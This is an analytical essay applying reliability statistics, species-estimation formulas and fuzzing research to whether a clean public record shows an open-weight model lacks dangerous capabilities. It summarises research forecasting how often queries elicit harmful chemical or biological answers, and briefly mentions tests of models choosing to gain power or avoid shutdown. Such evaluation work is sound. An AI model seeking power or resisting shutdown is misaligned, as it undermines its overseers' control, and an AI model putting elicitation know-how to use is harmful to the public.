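If all we know about a program is that it has run for some time without failing, the chance that it will run for the same length of time again without failing is one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, there are even odds that the program will fail within the next 1,000 hours. To have even odds of a billion failure-free hours, we would first have to observe a billion hours without a failure.

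If we treat the first public report of a dangerous capability as the failure, then after a year without a report, the chance of a second year without one is 50%. The chance of one more month without a report is 12/13, or about 92%, and the chance of ten more years is 1/11, or about 9%. The low ten-year figure is a problem for a decision about open weights, because the files will still be on people's computers in ten years.

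The formula also applies more naturally to competent attempts than to months, which are the wrong unit if the rate of attempts changes. After 100 competent attempts that found nothing, the odds are even that the next 100 will find nothing either. If the first 100 took a year and attempts then came ten times as fast, the next 100 would take only about five weeks.

A fair objection is that this treatment leaves out the most hopeful possibility, that the model lacks the capability and no report will ever come. Littlewood and Strigini's general formula does let an observer start with favourable beliefs. But in their example, someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million hours without failure must essentially have believed in those odds before the test began. Looking back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) said that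 they would now put much more emphasis on confidence, and saw advantages in collecting evidence that a program is completely free of the relevant faults. We can be fairly sure that a small model won't build a browser exploit if it can't write a simple working program. That assurance comes from watching it fail at easier tasks, and a year without reports adds little to it.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) at NASA calculated how long it would take to test directly whether a system has no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. That limit implies an average of 10 billion hours between failures, so a single copy would run for about 1.1 million years on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years, but they noted that the expense of such systems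 rarely allows more than 10. They concluded that statistical testing cannot establish reliability at that level.

A popular model has far more than 10,000 copies or users. With 10 million copies in constant use, Butler and Finelli's 10 billion hours would pass in about six weeks. Mass use can therefore reveal extremely rare failures in ordinary operation, which no test laboratory could have done in 1993. Defenders of the argument from public use are right to value this. But mass use provides little evidence about what happens when someone competently attempts a hazardous task, because everyday users seldom do so.

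Littlewood and Strigini describe data from some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in every 5,000 years of running time. An ordinary user can safely ignore such a fault, but an attacker who learns which input triggers it can supply that input every day.

Littlewood and Strigini also examined a track record of successive products. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and every success rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Nathan Lambert recalled two earlier waves of alarm, over GPT-2 and GPT-4, in which the feared harm did not occur. Counting these as two successes out of two gives a three-in-four chance that a third alarm will end the same way, and 20 out of 20 would give about 95%. Both figures assume that each case is a draw from the same population.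 Littlewood and Strigini thought that assumption doubtful for ordinary software, because nobody had a convincing measure of how similar two products were. It is even more doubtful for AI models, because people raise the alarm over a new model when it can do things that its predecessors couldn't.

### When engineers accept a record of use

Safety engineers sometimes accept long, trouble-free use as evidence. Two international standards, IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems and ISO 26262 for road vehicles, allow a manufacturer to argue that a component that was not developed under the standard is "proven in use". This argument closely resembles the one from public use of open-weight models, and its conditions come from people who have had to defend it to inspectors.

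The rule of three applies here too. According to *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, a post by an engineer at the chip maker Analog Devices, showing that a component fails less than once in 10 million hours takes 30 million failure-free hours at 95% confidence and 46 million at 99%. ISO 26262 requires only 70% confidence, which takes 12 million hours. Using 70% confidence for the hypothetical year would lower the limit from 3% to 1.2% per competent attempt, even with no additional attempts.

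Hours of use alone are not enough, however. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) calls the requirements "very demanding". The minimum evidence it lists includes a formal system for collecting failure data that separates safe failures from dangerous ones, records of hours in use and firmware revisions, and evidence that the new application is clearly comparable with the old. Nuclear regulators are stricter. Their common position, published by the British regulator ONR, is that operating experience alone does not justify a safety system, or even a system with a lesser role in safety. Three of the requirements bear directly on open-weight models: the same configuration, the same use, and reliable reporting of faults.

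The published file of an open-weight model is a fixed configuration, and anyone can check that two copies are identical. Makers of ordinary software often can't offer this, because they keep issuing updates. But anyone can also modify an open-weight model, and the regulators warn that uncontrolled changes to a program may make its operating history worthless as evidence. A year's experience with the published file is evidence about that file, but a version that an attacker has fine-tuned or put inside a new scaffold is a new configuration, which may have no operating history.

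The requirement that the use be the same is harder to meet, even for a temperature sensor. In *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, Ladkin (2013) imagines a sensor that has run for half a million hours without a dangerous failure. It has worked mostly at around 100°C, with rare spikes to 500°C, after which the operators shut the plant down and restarted the sensor. A new customer's plant reaches 500°C every day and keeps running. The sensor's design allows for this, so the assessor accepts the record. But the supplier has fitted new supporting chips that raise more error signals in the heat, and the software has never had to handle four signals at once. Its log overflows and it stops working about once every two weeks, while the required limit is one failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

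Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, gives an even closer parallel. A particular combination of inputs switches some critical programs into a maintenance mode, in which they no longer perform their safety function. The supplier's operating history usually contains no examples of this mode. If a customer's inputs match that history except for occasionally including the combination, the program will fail repeatedly despite its perfect record. Ladkin concludes that engineers must take the requirement of identical inputs literally, and notes that a malicious insider who knew the combination could keep the program out of action almost continuously.

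Like that insider, someone who deliberately elicits a dangerous capability chooses inputs that ordinary users rarely or never send. The nuclear regulators state that operating experience does not apply to functions that earlier users didn't use. By that rule, a year of using a model for letters, roleplay and website repairs supports the claim that it is safe for another year of the same work, but not the claim that it can't build exploits.

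Fault reporting is the condition that public use meets least well. Ladkin requires perfect detection, meaning that somebody has observed and recorded every failure, including those that other failures mask. In his sensor story, the part that failed was the logger. Analog Devices lists several problems with field records even for industrial products. Customers don't report minor failures, backup systems hide others, and manufacturers may count operating hours for units that are in storage as spares. Similarly, model download counts include copies that nobody ever ran. Criminals who get a working exploit out of a model also have a strong reason not to report it, unlike a factory that wants its money back for a faulty sensor.

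Engineers have argued about whether even the existing conditions are too loose. In 2013, Ladkin complained that IEC 61508 asked only for "sufficiently similar" use. *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW* (Loebl, 2013) reproduces a message in which Ladkin announced that a German committee had drafted tighter conditions. These would require the statistical properties of the proposed use to match those of the recorded past use, and the records to be truthful. A developer could probably meet such conditions for an unmodified model in one narrow, monitored job, but nobody could meet them for all the uses that strangers might make of its weights.

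### Forecasting from near misses

All these methods count each attempt as either a success or a failure, so a model that almost produced a dangerous answer scores the same zero as one that was nowhere near it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, presents a way to use that difference.

A language model picks its words partly by chance, so the same query can produce a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer the thousandth time. Jones and colleagues use the term "elicitation probability" for the chance that a query produces a given behaviour. One can estimate this probability by repeating the query many times and counting how often the behaviour appears. If the behaviour is one exact sentence, one can calculate the probability directly from those the model assigns to each word. Each of 1,000 refused queries in a test set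 then gets its own probability instead of a zero.

The highest of these numbers matter most, because a few very effective queries often account for much of the risk. A developer who expects 100,000 queries needs to know about the worst query in 100,000 but may have tested only 1,000. Extreme-value theory, which engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records, offers a way to extrapolate. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). If the top of the distribution follows the theory, the highest score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it.

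Suppose, for illustration, that among 1,000 test queries, the top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least one in 10^6, and the top 0.1% at least one in 10^4. Going from one query in 100 to one in 1,000 cuts the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight-line trend continues, each further tenfold step cuts it by another third. The worst query in 10,000 should then have an exponent of about 2.67, or a chance of one in 460, and the worst in 100,000 an exponent of about 1.78, or one in 60. No test query came close to working reliably, but the trend indicates that, with enough queries, one will. The rule of three, applied to 1,000 queries that were all refused, gives only a probable upper limit of 0.3% on the rate of harmful answers, which allows for 300 in the next 100,000.

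To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all seeking instructions for making it. They measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the corresponding base models were to give a specified harmful answer to each query. They then used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries, and compared the forecast with the measured value.

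The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 queries to make predictions for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been large. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries rather than just the top ones, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they falsely reassure developers.

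Most of these results concern the probability of one fixed answer, but a model can give dangerous help in many words. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers therefore sampled whole answers and checked each for a telltale keyword. Their forecasts of whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time were right in 75% of cases. They also tried the method on behaviour that no user had asked for. They wrote 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as those a company might give a sales assistant, and forecast the probability that the worst of them would make a model choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

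They also found that the total risk can be high even when no single query is likely to draw a harmful answer. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of drawing one, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. Billions of conversations can therefore reveal behaviour that is very unlikely in any one exchange, provided that somebody recognises it.

Jones and colleagues state that their method assumes the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution. They varied the number of queries but not the kind, and their simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers. They note that real adversaries may adapt, and that users may put models to new uses as capabilities change. They tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. A forecast from 1,000 queries to 10 billion would span seven orders, although they expect the method to extend to larger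 deployments.

Open weights make part of this forecasting easier, because anyone who has them can calculate the word probabilities exactly, without the developer's permission or a limit on queries. The hard part is finding a test set that represents what attackers will send. A test set of ordinary conversations would only support a forecast of the worst output in more ordinary conversations. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, and with them every elicitation probability, so a forecast for the published model does not carry over to a modified one.

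As an alternative, Jones and colleagues consider searching directly for the behaviour, by optimising prompts or fine-tuning the model until it appears. They point out that such a search can miss the behaviour if it is aimed at the wrong place, and can find cases too rare to arise in practice. The second drawback matters less for an open-weight model, because an attacker can run the same search and use whatever it finds.

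## Estimating what is undiscovered from what has been found

The rule of three applies when nothing has been found, but users of a popular open-weight model have usually posted things they didn't expect it to do. Most of these abilities are harmless, but the reports help estimate how much is still undiscovered. If nearly every new report describes a known ability, users have probably found most of what their way of using the model can bring out. If half the reports describe something new, many abilities remain to be found.

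Ecologists have long studied the same problem, because they can never catch every animal in a forest, and software testers have borrowed their formulas. To see how the formulas work, suppose a catalogue contains 200 reports of surprising abilities in one model. The reports describe 40 distinct kinds of ability, of which 18 appear in only one report each and six appear in exactly two.

### The chance that the next report is new

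The missing mass is the total probability that the next observation is of a kind never seen before. The Good-Turing estimate of it is the number of kinds seen exactly once, f₁, divided by the number of observations, n:

f₁ / n = 18 / 200 = 9%

This works because any of the 200 reports could equally well have arrived last. The last report would have described a new kind of ability only if no other report described the same kind, which is true of 18 of the 200. It therefore had a 9% chance of being new, and the next report should have about the same chance.

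The estimate assumes that the reports are independent and that future reports come from the same distribution as past ones. It doesn't require knowing how many kinds exist or how common each one is. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) gives a bound by the statistician Herbert Robbins, which limits the mean squared error to about 1/n for n reports. With 200 reports, the typical error is up to about 7 percentage points.

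A guarantee at 95% confidence is much looser. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes one that holds with probability 1 − γ, whatever the distribution:

error ≤ 1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/n)

With n = 200 and γ = 0.05, the error could be as large as 36 percentage points, so the true missing mass could be anywhere from zero to 45%. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 257,000 reports. The actual error will usually be smaller, because the guarantee covers the least favourable distribution, but a few hundred reports support only a rough estimate.

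The 9% is the estimated chance that the next report from the same sort of user will show a new kind of ability. It doesn't mean that 9% of the model's abilities remain undiscovered, or that there is a 9% chance of an undiscovered dangerous one. That 9% could come from 27 undiscovered kinds that each turn up once in 300 reports, or from a million that each turn up once in 11 million.

### How many kinds remain

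The Chao1 estimator gives a minimum for the number of kinds. It adds to the number already seen, S, a term based on the kinds seen once and twice:

S + f₁² / (2f₂) = 40 + 18² / (2 × 6) = 67

At least 27 kinds are therefore still missing. The formula follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Suppose the number of times a given kind appears in a record of this length follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ. The chance of missing that kind is e^(−λ), of seeing it once is λe^(−λ), and of seeing it twice is λ²e^(−λ)/2. Adding each of these over all kinds gives f₀, f₁ and f₂, the expected numbers of kinds missed, seen once and seen twice. By the inequality, f₁² can't exceed f₀ × 2f₂, so f₀ is at least f₁²/(2f₂).

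The two sides are equal only if every kind is equally easy to find. Some abilities are much harder to find than others, so the true number is probably above 67, and possibly far above. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies the estimator to model-generated text, also notes that it underestimates. The paper uses a less biased variant, S + f₁(f₁ − 1)/(2(f₂ + 1)), which gives about 62 for the hypothetical catalogue. The gap between 62 and 67 arises because few kinds appeared twice.

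Capture-recapture estimates the total from the overlap between two searches. Ecologists mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose that one team finds 20 surprising abilities in a model, a second team finds 15, and 5 are on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's 20. If it finds a quarter of everything, its 15 discoveries are a quarter of the total:

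20 × 15 / 5 = 60

Together the teams have found 30 kinds, so about 30 remain. This assumes that the two searches are independent. Suppose instead that both teams read the same forum and start from the same prompts, which raises the overlap to 10. The formula then gives 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The teams have found 25 of these, so only 5 seem to be missing. The model is the same in both cases, but imitation has hidden most of what the teams missed. (A tester who plants known faults avoids this problem, because the number planted is known.)

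Imitation also distorts the other two estimates. If one person repeats nine of the abilities reported only once and posts each result, the catalogue grows to 209 reports, with 9 kinds seen once and 15 seen twice. Although nobody has explored anything new, the Good-Turing estimate falls from 9% to 4.3%, and the Chao1 estimate of missing kinds falls from 27 to about 3.

People's taste for novelty has the opposite effect, making the missing mass look too large. Many users won't post an ability that everyone already knows about, and a careful editor may merge duplicate reports, so too many kinds of ability end up with a single report. Anyone using a public catalogue would have to know how strong each habit was to correct for it.

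### Predicting further discoveries

In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species only once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. He asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he could expect from another two years of trapping. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) uses Good and Toulmin's 1956 formula to calculate the answer: 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … = 75.

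The general formula, in which t is the length of the new search as a multiple of the old one, is

new kinds = f₁t − f₂t² + f₃t³ − …

The chance of missing a kind in the first search and finding it in the second is e^(−λ)(1 − e^(−tλ)). The alternating signs appear when this is expanded as a power series, in which the i-th term is plus or minus tⁱ times the chance of seeing the kind exactly i times in the first search. The observed counts can therefore replace the unknown probabilities. For the hypothetical catalogue, another 20 reports make t equal to 0.1, and the formula predicts 1.8 − 0.06, or about 1.7 new kinds.

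The formula works well up to t = 1, where the new search is as long as the old one. Beyond that, the terms with high powers of t can dominate the sum. Corbet caught six species 15 times each. If he had planned to return for four years instead of two, those six species alone would have added 6 × 2¹⁵, or 196,608, to the sum.

Orlitsky and colleagues control this growth by cutting the series off at a random point and averaging over the possible cut-offs, which cancels much of the error. They proved that such an estimator can predict up to a value of t proportional to the logarithm of n, and that no method can do fundamentally better for every distribution. Ignoring the constant, the logarithm is about 5 for n = 200 and about 23 for n = 10 billion. A record 50 million times as long therefore lets us predict only about four times as far ahead, relative to its own length.

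Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, separates the questions "how much could one discover?" and "how much will we discover?", which people sometimes confuse. Good and Toulmin's formula answers the second question for a search of limited length. A decision to publish weights depends more on the first, because people can search them indefinitely.

Longer forecasts require an assumption about the rarest kinds, commonly that their frequencies follow a power law. Eriksson then estimates the number of new kinds as S × ((1 + t)^α − 1), where α is f₁/S. In the hypothetical catalogue, α is 18/40, or 0.45. For ten times as many further reports as have been collected so far (t = 10), the formula predicts about 78 new kinds, bringing the total to 118, well above Chao1's minimum of 67. The forecast is reliable only if the power law holds, and it would be rash to assume that the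 frequencies of a model's abilities follow one because those of words or butterfly species roughly do.

Eriksson also gives a case in which prediction is hopeless. If all the animals live in a single cave, an explorer finds either none or all of them, and searching outside the cave gives no warning of them. A new scaffold could reveal a language model's abilities in the same sudden way. People who have used the model only in a chat window will have seen none of the abilities that depend on tools, and may find dozens within a week once they have the scaffold.

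### The worst that unfound faults could do

Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield, who work on software reliability, took a different approach. They assume that the number of faults is known and ask how much trouble the unfound ones could cause. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, start with a fault that causes failures at rate λ. The chance that nobody has found it after a time T is e^(−λT), so its expected contribution to later failures is λe^(−λT). If the fault causes frequent failures, somebody has almost certainly found it already. If failures are very rare, the fault hardly matters. The contribution is greatest in between, at λ = 1/T, where it equals 1/(eT). For N faults, the expected failure rate is therefore at most

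N / (eT)

where e is about 2.718. The bound holds however the failure rates are distributed. Treating each kind of ability as a fault and each report as a trial, the hypothetical catalogue gives 67/(2.718 × 200), or about 12%, which is close to the Good-Turing estimate of 9%. But 12% isn't a true ceiling, because 67 is only the smallest plausible number of kinds.

The bound also assumes that users' behaviour stays the same and that somebody detects and fixes each fault the first time it causes a failure. Bishop and Bloomfield partly relax the second assumption. If a fault causes d failures before anyone fixes it, the bound becomes Nd/(eT). If each failure has a 10% chance of being reported, d is about 10 and the bound is about ten times as high.

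The assumption that dangerous abilities are fixed once found is the harder one to meet for open weights, because the developer can't recall the copies. The bound therefore applies only to abilities that nobody has reported, and anyone with the weights can still use the known ones.

The same theory is somewhat reassuring when a fault probably doesn't exist. Littlewood and Strigini's even odds of a second quiet year assumed that the model has the capability. Suppose instead that there is only a 20% chance that it does. In the worst case, if the model has the capability, users have a 50% chance of exposing it in any given year. The chance that the first report comes in the second year is then 20% × ½ × ½, or 5%. Given a quiet first year, it is at most about 5.6%. The chance that a report ever comes can't exceed 20%. Most of this reassurance comes from the assumed 20% chance, and the quiet year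 adds little to it.

A change in how people use the system can invalidate the bound. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) gives the example of a program with three parts of equal length. The first part always runs, followed by one of the other two, which are alternative branches. During testing, one branch ran 99% of the time and the other 1%. If customers use both equally, the less-tested branch runs 50 times as often as it did in testing. Averaged over the program, the bound on failures rises about 17-fold.

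The change is far larger when a skilled team sets out to build exploits. In the hypothetical year of use, competent attempts made up one in 10 million conversations, so a team that makes only competent attempts uses that branch 10 million times as heavily as the public did. Bishop shows that testers can in principle protect the bound by running each branch in proportion to the amount of code behind it. Loops and shared subroutines usually prevent this in practice, and public use isn't balanced this way.

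### Software testing as species discovery

A fuzzer is a program that sends huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to another program and checks for crashes. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, describes meeting representatives of a company whose fuzzer helps certify medical devices. The certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough, so individual security researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

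*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats fuzzing as a biological survey. Each input is a captured animal, and each behaviour it triggers, such as running a particular branch of code, is a species. Ecologists' formulas then apply directly. If no input has exposed an error, the first one that does will trigger a new behaviour. The Good-Turing estimate f₁/n, the number of behaviours seen exactly once divided by the number of inputs, is therefore an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next random input exposes an error.

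Suppose a fuzzer has run a million inputs without an error, and 20 behaviours have appeared exactly once (f₁ = 20). The estimated Good-Turing limit is 20 in a million. The rule of three gives a tighter limit, 3 in a million, from the absence of errors alone. But the Good-Turing estimate also shows whether the fuzzer is still finding new behaviour. If f₁ has fallen close to zero, more inputs of the same sort are unlikely to reveal much.

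The computer scientist John Rushby argued in 1992 that an engineer can test a bridge at a few points because its behaviour varies smoothly between them, but a program can behave quite differently on two nearly identical inputs. Böhme replied that these estimators don't assume smoothness because they rely only on how often each behaviour appears. He added that typical programs don't resemble the awkward examples that critics construct. In *STADS*, he tested two estimators and an extrapolation formula on six open-source programs, using 8.2 months of fuzzing in total. The estimates became less biased and more precise as inputs accumulated.

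The claim applies only to behaviour that the fuzzer can reach. Some file formats begin with a "magic number", a fixed code that identifies the type of file. A fuzzer that never produces the right code may not trigger any of the interesting behaviour that depends on it, and its counts won't show what it is missing. Ordinary prompts may likewise fail to reach abilities that appear only after fine-tuning.

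The guarantee also covers only flaws that the checking software can recognise. Böhme notes that a fuzzer may trigger an attack that gives an intruder extra privileges but not register it as an error. Similarly, laypeople who can't judge biological instructions could elicit dangerous ones from a model without recognising them.

Many modern fuzzers also keep the inputs that reach new code and alter them to make the next batch. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that formulas designed for random testing "systematically and substantially" underestimate the remaining risk in such a search. The chance of finding a particular error rises over time, because each discovery makes the next one easier. An engineer who trusts the formulas may stop a search that should have run orders of magnitude longer.

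Users of AI models learn in a similar way, by copying the prompts that worked last month and building new scaffolds from the best existing ones. An estimate based on the first six months may therefore be too low for the next six, even if the formula was right for the inputs people sent in the first six.

The Good-Turing estimate can also be too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe an imaginary program in which the first 99 inputs leave 4 pieces of code that have run only once. The hundredth input takes a long, unvisited route, which raises the number to 1,021. Dividing by 100 gives 10.21, which cannot be a probability. They instead count the inputs that ran at least one piece of code seen only once. There are 3, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, the median error of their method was one fifth that of the Good-Turing estimate.

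Reports about AI models arrive in similar clusters, because one research paper may describe a dozen abilities. Suppose the 200 hypothetical reports came from 80 publications, and the 18 abilities reported only once all appeared in just six of them. Dividing 18 by 80 gives 0.225, the expected number of new abilities per publication. The chance that the next publication contains anything new is closer to 6/80, or 7.5%. An analyst should therefore count publications rather than abilities, but this doesn't remove the bias from users learning from one another.

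### What more users add

If a hundred million people have tried a model without exposing a dangerous capability, would another hundred million help? Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied the equivalent question for machines. They used more than four years of processor time to fuzz almost 300 open-source programs with two popular fuzzers. They simulated adding machines, rather than running thousands of them, by shortening the recorded times. This optimistically assumes that machines can share discoveries with no overhead.

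With 512 simulated machines, it took under a minute to expose the vulnerabilities that one machine had found in 5 hours and 40 minutes. But each time the number of machines doubled, the number of additional bugs found in the same time grew by only a roughly constant amount, or by even less. Finding linearly more bugs therefore required exponentially more machines.

Suppose, for example, that a random input has a one in 1,000 chance of triggering a program's first bug, a one in 10,000 chance of triggering the second, a one in 100,000 chance of triggering the third, and so on. Testers will probably find the first bug within a few thousand inputs. Each further bug takes about ten times as many inputs as the one before, so the tenth takes about a billion times as many as the first.

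If the same pattern holds for language models, the first million users find most of what ordinary use can reveal. The next hundred million find these abilities again, and much faster, but add only a few new ones. Going from 10 billion conversations a year to 20 billion might add one more discovery, or none. Böhme and Falk consider a company that increases its fuzzing machines a hundredfold, to 2.5 million, and finds and fixes five new critical bugs. By their law, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need another hundredfold increase, to 250 million machines, to find at most five more. A small group using a model just as the public does is therefore unlikely to find what the public has missed, which gives defenders of open release some reassurance.

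But the law assumes that every machine runs the same fuzzer. An attacker with a better method searches a different space, so the public's billions of failures may be only weak evidence about what that attacker could find. For the same reason, new users are most useful if they bring methods that earlier users lacked.

Böhme and Falk also found that discoveries can pick up again after slowing down. When they fuzzed the program libxml2 for three months, the pace of discovery rose unexpectedly and then settled into a second, steeper phase. Anyone watching only the first phase would have underestimated how much was left to find.

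### Counting what language models know

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied these methods to language models. They asked how many mathematical theorems and human diseases a model could name, including those that it had not yet named. Their procedure, KnowSum, works as follows:

1. Ask the model the same question many times. For theorems, the researchers made 30,000 requests for 20 names each, and for diseases, 3,000 requests for 50 names each.
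2. Discard invented answers by checking each name against outside sources, such as Wikipedia for theorems and the Human Disease Ontology for diseases.
3. Merge different names for the same thing, such as "Pythagorean theorem" and "Theorem of Pythagoras".
4. Count how many theorems or diseases appeared once, twice, three times and so on.
5. Use the smoothed version of Good and Toulmin's formula to predict how many more would appear in 100 times as many answers.

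The table gives their results for four of the nine models, counting only results with "theorem" in the name.

| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total | Share already named |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 82% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 | 38% |

ChatGPT-3.5 named more theorems than ChatGPT-4o, but ChatGPT-4o had the higher estimated total. A larger share of the names ChatGPT-4o produced were rare, which suggests that it had more left to name. Llama 3 70B named 1,777 of the estimated 7,564 diseases it knows, or 23%. Li and colleagues conclude that models typically express 20% to 50% of their estimated knowledge, although the shares for particular models and tasks ranged from about 10% to 100%.

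When part of the data was hidden and forecast from the rest, the forecasts were close for hidden parts one, two or three times as large as the visible part. The published totals extrapolate to 100 times the size of the data. Orlitsky and colleagues could guarantee accuracy only up to a factor on the order of the logarithm of the sample size, which is about 13 for 600,000 answers, so 100 is far outside that range. There is good evidence that these models store many more names than they list, but the totals are much less certain.

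The results also depended on how the researchers queried the model. Clearer instructions, requests for more names at a time, and sampling settings that made answers more varied all raised both the number of theorems found and the estimated total. Rewriting a prompt doesn't change what the model knows, so the formula estimates how many names a particular prompt would eventually produce rather than everything the model knows.

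KnowSum also counts only names. Li and colleagues point out that knowing a theorem's name isn't the same as understanding it. Similarly, a model may be able to name every known disease without being able to help anyone cause an outbreak. Li and colleagues add that the method would be hard to apply even to proof techniques, since a complex proof may combine several. Dangerous capabilities are even harder to count.

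### What a catalogue leaves out

The first obstacle to using these formulas on dangerous capabilities is that there is no agreed rule for deciding when two reports show the same capability. Li and colleagues could treat two theorems as the same if they led to the same webpage, but capabilities have no such index. If we sort the 200 hypothetical reports under five broad headings, such as persuasion and hacking, every heading will probably contain many reports, and the estimated missing mass will be zero. If we count every combination of task, target and method separately, each report may be unique, and the estimate will be 100%. Neither estimate is wrong, and the formula gives no basis for choosing between the two ways of sorting.

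The estimates also don't depend on how harmful an ability is. Good-Turing weights each kind by its frequency, and rare abilities aren't necessarily severe. The missing 9% in the catalogue may be entirely harmless abilities, such as writing in an obscure verse form. A dangerous capability that appears in one of every 10 million reports would add only 0.00001 percentage points to the missing mass. We could build a catalogue of dangerous capabilities alone, but for the models in question it would often be empty. These formulas can't extrapolate when no kinds have been seen once or twice, so the only evidence left would be the number of failed attempts.

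Finally, a catalogue describes only what the current search method can reach. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* states that its estimates cover what its own sampling has yet to draw, "not what no sampling process could ever find". More elaborate estimators have the same limit. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which adapts Good-Turing to deployed machine-learning systems, also counts situations that have appeared too rarely for the system to handle reliably, but it still needs a sample of situations to start from. Even a complete catalogue of what older models did in chat couldn't have been used to estimate what they would do inside the software harness that Niels Provos used to search for zero-days, because none of its entries came from that harness.

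## What open-source security shows about many eyes

We can compare these estimates with experience from open-source software. Anyone can read its code, millions of people run it, and researchers have recorded for decades which flaws were found, when, and by whom. Defenders of open weights often cite that record, as Nvidia's July letter did. The public has been good at finding bugs that get in users' way, but much worse at finding flaws that only an attacker would trigger.

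### Linus's law

The programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" and called this Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, who started the Linux operating system. In *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1999), Raymond also wrote, more carefully, that if a project has enough beta-testers and co-developers, they will quickly pin down almost every problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone.

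Raymond argued that more users exercise a program in more ways, and that each co-developer brings different tools and habits of thought. Adding people therefore raises the chance that one of them will easily understand a bug that baffles most of the others. They can work in parallel with little coordination, and they select themselves, since only someone interested enough to learn the program will send in a fix. Torvalds added that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands it, and that finding it is harder than understanding it.

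The careful version of the law is narrower than the slogan, since it concerns people who read the code and want the program to work, and it allows for exceptions. Raymond's main evidence was that Linux ran for months or years without crashing. He thought that if the law were false, a system that so many people had altered should have collapsed under its undiscovered bugs. But a security flaw may disrupt nothing until an attacker sends the right input, so a system can run smoothly for years with many such flaws.

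### Three famous flaws

The best-known flaws in open-source software had been in heavily used code for between two and 25 years.

| Flaw | Software | In releases from | Made public | Finder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic | 2012 | April 2014 | Neel Mehta of Google and, independently, engineers at Codenomicon |
| Shellshock | Bash, which runs typed commands | 1989 | September 2014 | Stéphane Chazelas |
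| Log4Shell | Log4j, which records events in Java programs | 2013 | December 2021 | Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba Cloud |

None of the finders was an ordinary user who ran into a failure. Mehta was auditing OpenSSL's code, and the Codenomicon engineers were improving a tool that tests security protocols. Chazelas found Shellshock by thinking about how Bash handles variables it inherits from other programs. Chen was on a professional security team, and speakers at a 2016 security conference had already described the kind of attack that Log4Shell allowed.

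Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. Much of the internet relied on OpenSSL, but the project received only about $2,000 a year in donations, and few people had the time to examine its code. Heartbleed attacks left nothing abnormal in a server's ordinary logs, so most operators could not tell afterwards whether anyone had used the flaw against them.

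Discovery sped up once people knew where to look. Within days of the Shellshock announcement, other researchers found several related flaws in the same part of Bash. The code had not changed and Bash had no more users than the week before, but skilled people were now examining the few hundred lines that contained the flaws.

### Faults that appear once in 5,000 years

*Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products*, a 1984 paper by Edward Adams of IBM, explains why heavy use leaves so many faults in place. Adams used service records from nine IBM products to estimate how often each fault would affect a single user. His data are the source of the figure Littlewood and Strigini quoted, that about a third of faults cause an error only once in 5,000 years of running time. A small minority of the faults caused most of the failures that customers noticed. Adams concluded that customers should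 install fixes in advance only for those few, because every fix risks introducing a new error.

A large user base can expose even a fault this rare, as Raymond described in Linus's law. If a million machines run a program constantly, a fault that causes one failure per 5,000 years of running time will cause about 200 failures a year. If one owner in ten reports the failure, the developers receive about 20 reports a year.

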